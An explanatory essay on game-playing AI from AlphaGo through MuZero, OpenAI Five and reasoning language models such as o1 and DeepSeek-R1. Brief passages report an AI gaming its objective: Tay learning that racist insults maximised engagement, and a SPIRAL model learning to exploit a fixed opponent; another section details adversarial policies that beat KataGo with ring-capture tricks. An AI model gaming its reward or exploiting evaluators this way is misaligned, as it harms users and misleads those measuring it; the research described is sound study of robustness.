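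These examples are also selective, because nobody had surveyed experts systematically. Yamashita's projection was less secure than its accuracy suggests. Progress slowed for a while after he made it, and Brundage admits that an updated version would probably have given a later date. But other programs also improved rapidly just before AlphaGo's victory became public. Darkfmcts3, which one or two people at Facebook had built using neural networks, rose two or three amateur ranks in a few months to reach 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly after its makers added neural networks. DeepMind's comparison chart left out these improvements, which made AlphaGo's lead look somewhat larger than it was.

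Brundage's main argument concerned resources. DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than any earlier Go program had, and it used much more hardware. AlphaGo's rating varied greatly with the number of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that ran its networks:

| Program | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 8 | 2,890 |
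| AlphaGo | 280 | 3,168 |

Brundage understated AlphaGo's strength in concluding that with one GPU it would have been only slightly better than the leading programs. A lead of 252 points over Crazy Stone means winning about 81% of games, and AlphaGo had less time per move in the hardware tests. However, most of the total gap of 1,239 points appeared only as DeepMind added hardware. Hardware alone doesn't explain that part of the gap, because an older program without neural networks would have had little use for hundreds of GPUs. The networks let DeepMind turn more computing power into better play, though with diminishing returns. Going from one GPU to eight added 709 points, and going from eight to 280 added only 278.

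Brundage also made a forecast by extending the hardware trend to about five minutes of thinking per move, which gave a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee's. Since DeepMind was improving the program too, he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. This risky public prediction proved correct.

The victory surprised Coulom and others who knew the subject well. It may have come a few years ahead of the trend for small teams with modest computers, as Brundage acknowledged, but the record doesn't show that experts generally thought it was ten years away. We should be careful about treating the surprise as evidence of how close general AI was, because part of it arose from forecasters not considering what would happen if a rich company took up the problem.

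### What made Go tractable

Go was too large to search exhaustively, but in other ways it was an unusually convenient problem. In their methods section, Silver and colleagues define the class of games to which their approach applied. Four features did most of the work:

- The rules were fixed. What AlphaGo learned from one game therefore applied to the next. Even small changes could matter. The value network had trained only on games in which White received 7.5 points for moving second, so DeepMind kept that figure in its handicap games, where the usual rules would have dropped it.
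- Both players could see the whole board. The value network could judge a position from the stones alone, with no need to guess what the opponent was hiding.
- The rules worked as a perfect simulator. For any position and move, the program could calculate exactly what the board would look like next. This let it generate millions of practice games and test thousands of possible continuations before each move, all without touching a real board.
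- Every game ended in a win or a loss. The program could calculate the result from the final position, so each practice game came with a correct label at no cost. One player's win was always the other's loss, so there was also no question of what a good outcome would be.

Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* quotes Hassabis as saying in December 2018 that board games are "quite easy in some ways" because the way one state leads to the next is well specified and easy to learn. He thought the real world was much harder to figure out, but that a system would need to understand it in order to plan.

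### The objections and DeepMind's reply

Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* called AlphaGo's victory a decisive step toward overtaking natural intelligence. In the same magazine, Littman's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (2016) described it as impressive but relatively narrow. In The Irish Times (2016), the legal scholar Ryan Calo said AlphaGo's play was "not really human-level understanding", though he wondered what else such a program might come to understand.

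Jean-Christophe Baillie, the founder of Novaquark, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AlphaGo Is Not AI* (2016) that an AGI would have to make sense of the world for itself, whereas the designers of existing programs supply all the meaning. In AlphaGo's case, people had decided that certain numbers stood for stones and that +1 stood for winning, but the program processed them only as numbers.

Synced's *Why AlphaGo is not AI* (2017) summarises the rest of Baillie's argument, which relies on an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more unknown symbols, so the learner never discovers what any of them mean. Baillie thought deep learning organised information well but did not connect it to the world. He believed a system needs a body to make that connection, and concluded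 that there could be no AI without robotics. He thought the system would also need a way to share meanings with others and a motive of its own, such as curiosity.

Baillie was right that AlphaGo's designers had defined its whole world in advance. His conclusion about robotics looks much weaker now, because language models can handle many subjects without a body, though people still disagree about whether these models understand what they write.

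Tsang objected on more practical grounds that Go has features most real problems lack. His main example was medical diagnosis. A Go program receives the complete position, but a doctor has to decide which tests to order, and each one costs money and may cause discomfort. The aim is also less clear, because the doctor must weigh accuracy against cost and the patient's comfort and wishes, and there may be no single best balance. Many real problems also involve important hidden information and have no fixed turns or clear winner and loser. Tsang thought researchers could deal with some of these difficulties, and he called AlphaGo a small but significant step towards AGI.

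DeepMind replied that AlphaGo's methods were more general than AlphaGo itself. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, stressed that the program had learned how to win through general machine-learning techniques and was not an expert system built from hand-written rules. He hoped these techniques could one day help with problems like climate modelling and the analysis of complex diseases. He told MIT Technology Review that Google might first apply them to better personal assistants. Silver and colleagues could also point to Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers had used in planning, scheduling and other fields after it improved Go programs.

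This reply is fair for the neural networks and the reinforcement learning, since DeepMind had already used both for Atari, but it is less convincing for the system as a whole. Brundage noted that Go specialists on the team had shaped the design and that the search used some hand-written features. One input to the networks, for example, indicated whether a common capturing sequence called a ladder would succeed. More importantly, general methods can still depend on special conditions. AlphaGo's search needs a way to work out what each move will lead to, and its self-play needs a reliable way to score the result, neither of which a hospital would have even if it adopted the same networks.

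The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The critics were right that AlphaGo offered no system transfer, but DeepMind was claiming only method transfer. Brundage described progress so far as "general approaches for building narrow systems" and warned that this did not imply much progress towards general ones. Hassabis wrote just after the match, in *What we learned in Seoul with AlphaGo*, that DeepMind was still a long way from a machine that could flexibly learn the full range of human intellectual tasks.

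### Public and government interest in Korea and China

The match drew enormous attention in East Asia, where Go has been part of educated culture for centuries. After the first game, a Google representative told Hassabis that Korean outlets had published more than 3,300 articles about him overnight, according to The Verge's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*. Hassabis wrote in a post after the match that Go board sales had surged in Korea, tens of millions of people in China had watched live, and a hashtag about the match had received 200 million page views on the Chinese social network Weibo. In 2026 he put the worldwide audience at more than 200 million people.

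Within days of the final game, South Korea's government also announced that it would invest 1 trillion won, then about $860 million, in AI research over five years. The investor and AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee called the defeats of Lee Sedol and Ke Jie a "Sputnik moment" for East Asia, comparing them to the Soviet satellite launch that shocked the United States in 1957. The historian Hansen Hsu writes in *AI and Play, Part 2* (2020) that these defeats spurred China to invest billions in deep learning. It's hard to say how much of this money would have come anyway, since neural networks were already succeeding at commercially useful tasks such as recognising images and speech. But the match gave officials a vivid reason to act, and although AlphaGo could only play Go, the money could support research on any kind of AI.

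## From AlphaGo to MuZero, with less built in at each step

AlphaGo learned from human games, used some hand-written Go features and searched with a perfect simulator of the rules. Between 2017 and 2019 DeepMind built three successors, each without something the previous program had needed. They are a good test of whether removing assumptions can make a narrow system more general. The method became much more general, but each trained program still played only one game.

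### AlphaGo Zero and the self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games. It also dropped AlphaGo's hand-written features and quick playouts, and used one neural network both to suggest moves and to judge positions. Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) reports that it reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reports that it then won 100 games to zero against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

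In AlphaGo Zero, the tree search replaced human players as the teacher, through a loop:

1. The network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search guided by these numbers runs hundreds of simulations. The share of visits each move receives is usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because the search has looked at what might happen next.
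3. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's visit shares, and its estimates towards the actual result.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which therefore produce better moves to learn from.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the error that training reduces as

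(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large connection strengths. Here z is the actual result, v the network's estimate, π a move's share of the search visits and p the probability the network gave it. The sum covers all legal moves.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and estimates the result at +0.2. After 800 simulations, the search has visited A 200 times, B 560 times and C 40 times, so their shares are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The program plays B and wins. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is 1.09, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search shares. Training therefore raises the estimate and shifts probability from A to B, and the next search in a similar position will try B sooner.

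A loop like this could keep training the network on its own mistakes. The rules largely prevent that, because they determine the correct result of every finished game.

### AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go

AlphaGo Zero still used some special properties of Go. A Go position keeps its meaning if you rotate or reflect the board, so the program turned each training position into eight. DeepMind had also tuned the search settings for Go. AlphaZero, which followed in December 2017, dropped the rotations and reflections and allowed for draws. It used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The only exception was the amount of random exploration, which depended on the typical number of legal moves.

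Silver, Hubert and colleagues matched AlphaZero against a leading program in each game, with one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost | Practice games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 | 21 million |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate its practice games. Generating those games on one chip would have taken more than two years.

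The chess result also bears on the old argument about brute force. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, because its network picked out the most promising lines, much as Shannon had wanted. Earlier chess programs based on Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than those using alpha-beta. Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo search worked for AlphaZero because it is less affected by a neural network's occasional large errors in judging positions. Alpha-beta takes the best or worst score at each level, so one error can determine its choice, whereas Monte Carlo search averages many scores and the errors tend to cancel out. McCarthy was right that selective search had more to offer chess, but it needed judgement that programmers had failed to write by hand. AlphaZero learned that judgement, using computing power that nobody had in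 the 1970s.

### How MuZero learned a model of the game

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal replies and recognise the end of a game. A robot in a kitchen has no such rulebook. In 2019 Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which replaced the rules inside the search with three learned functions:

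- **Representation** turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers.
- **Dynamics** takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- **Prediction** takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

To evaluate moving left and then up in Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero encodes the recent frames with the representation function. It applies the dynamics function once for "left" and again for "up", then uses the prediction function to estimate how good the resulting state is. The tree search simulates many such sequences before the program moves.

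In training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds the actions into its model for five steps. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted action probabilities with those from the search, and the value estimates with what followed. The hidden state doesn't have to reproduce the screen, so the model can leave out scenery and keep only what helps it plan.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record on the 57 Atari games, with a median score of 2,041% on a scale where a human tester scores 100%. The previous best program, R2D2, had a median of 1,921%. MuZero beat R2D2 on 42 of the games but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

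The learned model worked much better in Go than in Atari games. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to 100 times as much search time as in training, and it did as well as a search that used the real rules. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate.

MuZero also depended on the rules, although it is described as a program without them. The game software supplied the legal moves in the current position, carried out each move and returned the result. MuZero didn't use the rules to plan, but it practised in an environment that enforced them perfectly.

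### What all three programs still needed

Each successor needed a score to maximise, such as a win in a board game or points in Atari, and practice on a scale that only software can provide. Someone who played ten games of chess every day would take about 12,000 years to play as many as AlphaZero did. MuZero's main Atari runs used 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play.

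DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game. AlphaZero's chess network received an 8-by-8 board described by 119 layers of numbers, while its Go network received a 19-by-19 board with 17 layers. The chess network couldn't accept a Go position as input. Removing assumptions therefore extended the method from one game to 60, but the trained networks did not transfer between games.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on how simple a general learner could be

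AlphaGo Zero revived an older debate about how AGI might arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued over whether one AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected broad ability to depend on a lot of accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter much more.

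In October 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that the new program was evidence for his side. His case went roughly like this:

1. AlphaGo Zero threw away everything people had learned about Go over centuries, and it played better as a result.
2. A single laboratory achieved this with a simpler system, without assembling components from a large market.
3. Go programs went from never having seriously threatened a professional to far surpassing all of them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself.
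4. If broad ability really required slow accumulation and many specialised parts, progress in Go should not have looked like this.

He acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But people had the same information about the game and still took centuries to learn to play it well.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman performance at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most practical problems require complicated combinations of such tools, so finding another is little evidence about whether a few of them would be enough for AGI. He thought the best evidence would be how complex broad systems turned out to be once people had built some.

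Hanson's reply was strong in 2017, because a Go program can generate everything it needs to know from the rules, whereas self-play can't reveal a drug's side effects. Language models have since provided the kind of evidence he asked for. On simplicity, that evidence favours Yudkowsky, because one fairly uniform type of network can handle a very wide range of subjects. Yudkowsky later said that even he was surprised by how simple a design this took. Hanson's estimate that AGI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks much too long.

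AlphaGo Zero was a misleading guide to the value of accumulated human knowledge, though. Yudkowsky took it to confirm his view that "our accumulated skills are crap", but language models became broad by training on text that is largely a record of those skills.

### Marcus on what programmers still supplied

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) objected that the program's designers had built in a great deal, including the rules, the layout of the board and the tree search. They also chose a convolutional network, which can recognize a shape anywhere on the board without relearning it for each location. Many of the designers knew Go very well, including Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten.

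Marcus concluded that the program showed the value of building in the right structure. A person can learn a new game from its rules, switch to a board of another size or try to lose on purpose, but AlphaZero could do none of this without retraining. He also criticised DeepMind's strategy of removing one assumption after another, because a small set of built-in mechanisms that is enough for one category of problem may not be enough for others.

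MuZero is the best reply to Marcus, who had predicted that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero handled both while using less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero. It kept the built-in tree search, but tree search is useful for many kinds of planning, so building it in restricts a system much less than building in facts about Go.

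Some of his other claims have held up better. He thought tree search was of little value in Atari, and extra search helped MuZero much less there than in Go, though searching during training clearly improved its play in Ms. Pac-Man. He also doubted that a Go program could learn as well in a similar time without convolution or something like it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes a Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of network that assumes less than a convolutional one about how patterns repeat. The program reached the level of the best human players when it had plenty of time to search, but it was slower to train than a convolutional program and weaker when both used the same amount of computing per move.

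### Domingos on how unusual games are

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that he doubted AlphaZero's ideas would "generalize readily", because games are so unusual. One difference, which Tsang had also raised, is that goals are less clear outside games. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, had the goal of engaging people, and Domingos said it learned that racist insults did this best. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

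Imperfect simulators are another obstacle. In the same article, the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn explained that a simulator can teach a robot arm basic physics but misses details of touch that matter for screwing on a bottle cap.

The point about simulation applies only partly to MuZero, which can plan with a model learned from experience. Researchers have also applied these methods outside games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work that used MuZero in video compression, to control how much data the software uses for different parts of a video. DeepMind's AlphaProof reuses AlphaZero's method to prove mathematical theorems. As in games, software can check the results in both problems, and a system can make as many attempts as the available computing power allows. Domingos's doubt was therefore too broad if he meant that the ideas would stay within games, but he was right that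 they would not spread easily to problems without those features.

### Strange strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

Even in Go, beating the best players did not fully measure mastery. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned through AlphaZero-style self-play. The attacker practised against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's weights.

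Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained another attacker against the corrected program, and it found a much deeper weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically gave itself a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game, and often recognised the danger only one move before the capture. This attack also worked against the original KataGo:

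| Search visits KataGo made per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits KataGo was already much stronger than any person, and 10 million visits could take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs. With about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, it had learned to exploit KataGo without becoming good at Go.

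A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and repeated the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people used the same trick against several other leading Go programs.

### Attempts at repair

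KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But after more training, the attacker used a variation on the same trick to win 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that made 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs. They examined later KataGo versions with more of this training. They also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to defend itself. Finally, they tested their vision transformer, in case convolution had caused the weakness. New attackers still beat all three programs often, even when the programs made 65,536 visits per move:

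| Repair | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, and after nine rounds KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to attackers it had already faced. But it didn't generalise well enough to handle new versions of the ring, which people find no harder than the old ones. One attacker beat an updated KataGo with an entirely different trick that led it to give away two stones for no good reason.

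Since a different type of network failed in the same way, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that expose its mistakes. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding new attacks with less computation so that a program can train on many more of them.

The contest was somewhat unfair to the programs because their attackers could practise against an opponent that never adapted, an advantage no human champion's challengers have. But the expert who beat KataGo by hand had no special access to its network, and novices can learn to defend against the trick from a short explanation.

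Lee Sedol and Ke Jie were trying to play good Go, so they had little reason to steer a game into these strange positions. Their defeats were strong evidence that AlphaGo could beat excellent players who played normally, but much weaker evidence that such programs understood basic ideas about when a group of stones is safe. To test that, researchers needed opponents trained to find the programs' mistakes, even if those opponents were otherwise terrible at Go.

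## What game research passed on to language models

Like DeepMind, OpenAI hoped to reach general intelligence through games. It published its technical goals (OpenAI, 2016) three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when the organisation was six months old. It planned to measure progress by how well an agent could achieve its user's aims in a wide range of environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Its projects were a household robot, an agent that understood ordinary language, and a single agent that could solve a wide variety of games. OpenAI called games "virtual mini-worlds" and hoped that working on them would produce general learning algorithms.

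Later that year OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training programs on many computer tasks. MIT Technology Review reported the hope that these programs would apply what they had learned in one setting to another. But OpenAI's best-known game project focused on a single game.

### OpenAI Five and Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain why it was a new kind of challenge. Their program, OpenAI Five, chose about 20,000 actions in a 45-minute game, whereas a game of Go lasts about 150 moves. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so players have to work out what their opponents are doing elsewhere.

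OpenAI Five did not use tree search. A neural network chose each action directly, and five copies of it each controlled one of the team's heroes. It learned by self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. It is hard to tell from a win which of 20,000 actions helped, so OpenAI also gave rewards for things like collecting resources.

Success came mainly from scale. Training took ten months and about as much computing as a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would do in 770 days. The game and the network design kept changing during that time, so the team developed ways to transfer what an old network had learned to a new one, and used them more than twenty times. When they later trained the final network design from scratch on the final version of the game, it took two months and a fifth of the computing, and the new network won over 98% of its games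 against the original.

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, a team called OG, by two games to none. The match had several restrictions:

- Players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.
- The organisers removed items that let one player control several units at once.
- Hand-written rules decided which items and abilities the program bought.
- The program received data directly from the game, so it never had to read a screen or click around the map for information.

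Knowing how to use and counter a hundred other heroes is a large part of professional skill, so the result shows mastery of a reduced version of Dota 2.

OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days to see whether unusual tactics could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and about 99% when the 3,140 games that people abandoned are excluded. This was a better test than two games against OG, though the opponents had much less time to find weaknesses than the programs that learned to beat KataGo.

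At about the same time, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional level at StarCraft II, another complex game. It learned partly from recordings of human games. It also trained in a league, where some agents learned specifically to beat certain others. Tseng and colleagues later suggested similarly varied opponents for Go.

Neither program could do anything outside its own game, but Berner and colleagues expected their method to work for any two-team contest that computers could simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel. Those conditions exclude most of what people want a general AI to do.

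### Broad ability came from text

In June 2018, the month OpenAI Five's training began, OpenAI published the first of its GPT language models. Later versions learned from much more text, with much more computing power, but still by predicting what came next in a text. By 2020 GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions on many subjects.

Game milestones contributed very little to large language models such as GPT-3. The transformer, the type of network these models use, came from research on translation, and GPT-3's training involved no reinforcement learning. In 2016 OpenAI wrote that no promising algorithms existed for holding a conversation or following complex instructions, and that it expected to need new ones. Large-scale text prediction later provided most of what was missing. If nobody had built a Go or Dota 2 program, someone could probably still have built GPT-3 in much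 the same way.

The two efforts shared people. Berner and colleagues thank Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT, for technical discussions. Both projects also showed how much an existing method could gain from more computing power. But the clearest contributions of game research came later, in the further training developers give a language model after it has learned from text.

### PPO, from Dota 2 to human preferences

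OpenAI Five learned with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO. OpenAI researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It deals with a common problem in reinforcement learning. A program collects some experience and changes its behaviour in response, but if it changes too much at once, that experience is no longer a good guide and its play can collapse. PPO limits how much the program gains from changing the probability of an action. For each action, training tries to increase

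min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number, often 0.2.

Suppose an action had a probability of 10% and an advantage of +2. Raising the probability to 12% makes r 1.2 and the expression 2.4. At 15%, r × A would be 3, but the clipped version is still 2.4, and the formula takes the smaller number. Raising the probability beyond 12% therefore brings no further gain until the program has collected new experience.

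In 2022 OpenAI used PPO to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. The process had three stages:

1. People wrote good answers to a set of requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings.
3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and PPO made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

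OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way, with a reward model in place of a game's score. In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind used Atari games to help develop this idea, testing whether a program could learn from human preferences.

The evidence for this connection is strong because the Dota 2 project and ChatGPT used the same algorithm, PPO. But the Dota 2 project didn't invent PPO. It only showed that the algorithm worked on an enormous scale. PPO has also proved replaceable, since several of the later language model experiments described below use other algorithms, including one from 1992. And PPO mainly improved ChatGPT's behaviour, while most of the model's knowledge came from text.

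### Noam Brown's path from poker to o1

Noam Brown worked on poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University before he joined OpenAI. In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) recalls that the annual competition between poker programs had turned into a contest to build larger models. In 2015 the university's program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet).

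Its successor, Libratus, spent more time searching for a good strategy during each hand, and it beat four professionals in 2017. In a talk reported by VentureBeat, Brown said that letting Libratus search for 20 seconds before a decision had the same effect as making the model 100,000 times larger. No model that large existed for comparison, so the figure is presumably an extrapolation, but even a far smaller effect would have been a good reason to use some computing power during play instead of spending it all on training.

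Brown later worked at Meta on Cicero, which played the negotiation game Diplomacy by combining a language model with a separate planning algorithm. He then joined OpenAI, which in 2024 released o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Sequoia Capital, which interviewed Brown and two colleagues, o1 could backtrack when an approach failed, and its results improved as it spent more time reasoning.

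o1 resembles the poker program Libratus only in principle. Libratus used the rules of poker to calculate where each choice could lead. o1 has no such rules for most problems, so it writes out a line of reasoning, looks for mistakes and tries something else.

Poker research's contribution to o1 is hard to establish. The account comes mostly from Brown, who gave it after o1 had succeeded, and other people shared the credit for the model. An OpenAI team called MathGen had been teaching models to solve competition mathematics since 2022, before he arrived. His experience probably made him more confident that longer thinking would improve results, but the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI needed it. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, based on an interview with him, notes that this kind of reasoning became possible only after GPT-4. If so, search was useful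 only once a model had learned a great deal from text.

### DeepSeek-R1 and checkable rewards

OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The most informative part describes R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions.

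R1-Zero learned from a checkable reward, one that a program can calculate. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule in a later experiment, but with 1 point for a correct answer and only 0.1 for the format. No person or reward model had to judge the reasoning.

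Training repeated the following steps:

1. The model wrote a group of answers to the same problem.
2. A program scored each answer.
3. Each answer's advantage was its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores varied.
4. Training made the text of above-average answers more likely and that of below-average ones less likely, with a limit on each change like the one in PPO.

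If correct answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Correct answers to harder problems get a larger advantage because fewer answers in the group are correct.

DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Its average score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers grew much longer during training, and it began to check and revise its own work. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added some worked examples and further training, partly to make the reasoning readable. R1 scored 79.8%. Later reasoning models reached gold-medal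 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

DeepSeek also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and reported that it didn't work well. A Go program chooses from about 250 moves at each turn, whereas a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, and a long answer may contain thousands of tokens. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, but then it tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. The search also needed a network to evaluate unfinished reasoning, as AlphaGo's value network evaluated unfinished games, and that network was very difficult to train. DeepSeek said its failure didn't mean the approach could never work.

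R1 is very good evidence that trial and error with a reliable score can improve a language model's reasoning, but weaker evidence that game research was responsible. DeepSeek couldn't reuse AlphaGo's search, which was its most distinctive part. R1 used the more general idea of trial and error, which depended on two of the conditions that had made Go convenient: a program could determine the correct result, and the model could make as many attempts as its developers could afford.

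R1-Zero, whose name recalls AlphaGo Zero, relied more on human work than its namesake did. AlphaGo Zero began with random play, whereas R1-Zero began as a language model already trained on trillions of tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics, and it practiced on problems that people had written.

### Whether games teach a language model to reason

The supply of good practice problems with known answers is limited, but a game can generate and score new situations indefinitely. Researchers have therefore tested whether playing games makes a language model better at other kinds of reasoning.

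In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves, then gave them eight tests, mostly in mathematics. In the table, a base model is one that has not yet had the usual training in following instructions.

| Model | Type | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
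| Qwen3-8B | Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B | Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained to follow instructions | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Trained to reason | 60.4 | 61.8 |

The experiment compared self-play with three alternatives. When the smaller Qwen model imitated 25,000 games played by a stronger model, its average rose only to 39.7%. Training collapsed against random opponents. Against a fixed opponent, the model's win rate climbed from 0 to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play, apparently because it had learned to exploit that opponent. Self-play itself therefore seems to have contributed to the gains in reasoning.

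However, the base models gained 8 to 10.5 percentage points, while the two models with further training gained 2 points or less. Much of the larger gain may come from learning to set out an answer step by step, which developers normally teach in other ways. Liu and colleagues' game results are consistent with this. An instruction-trained model with no game training won 57.6% of its games against a Gemini model, almost as many as the 59.5% won by the model trained on all three games.

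They also found that the trained model worked through separate cases in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions, and concluded that the habit had transferred. But similar percentages don't show where the habit came from, and the model may have learned it from mathematical text, which is full of arguments by cases. *Stratagem* (2026) raises a related concern, that a reward for winning doesn't distinguish general reasoning from facts about one game, such as a king beating a queen.

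Xie and colleagues trained a model that handles both images and text. After it practised a version of Snake, its average score rose from 54.9% to 82.6% on questions about counting and arithmetic with pictured objects, and from 44.8% to 55.0% on geometry. Its score on more general mathematics rose only from 47.7% to 49.4%. When they replaced the correct moves with random ones, training barely changed the overall average, so the model needed accurate feedback. Training it to imitate correct moves made it worse overall.

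Another possible explanation for the small gain in general mathematics is that the game instructions included hints on how to think, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple along the grid. Without these hints, the mathematics score was 48.0%, only 0.3 points above that of the untrained model. The gain on pictured objects remained large, so the model learned something from Snake, but probably not much mathematics.

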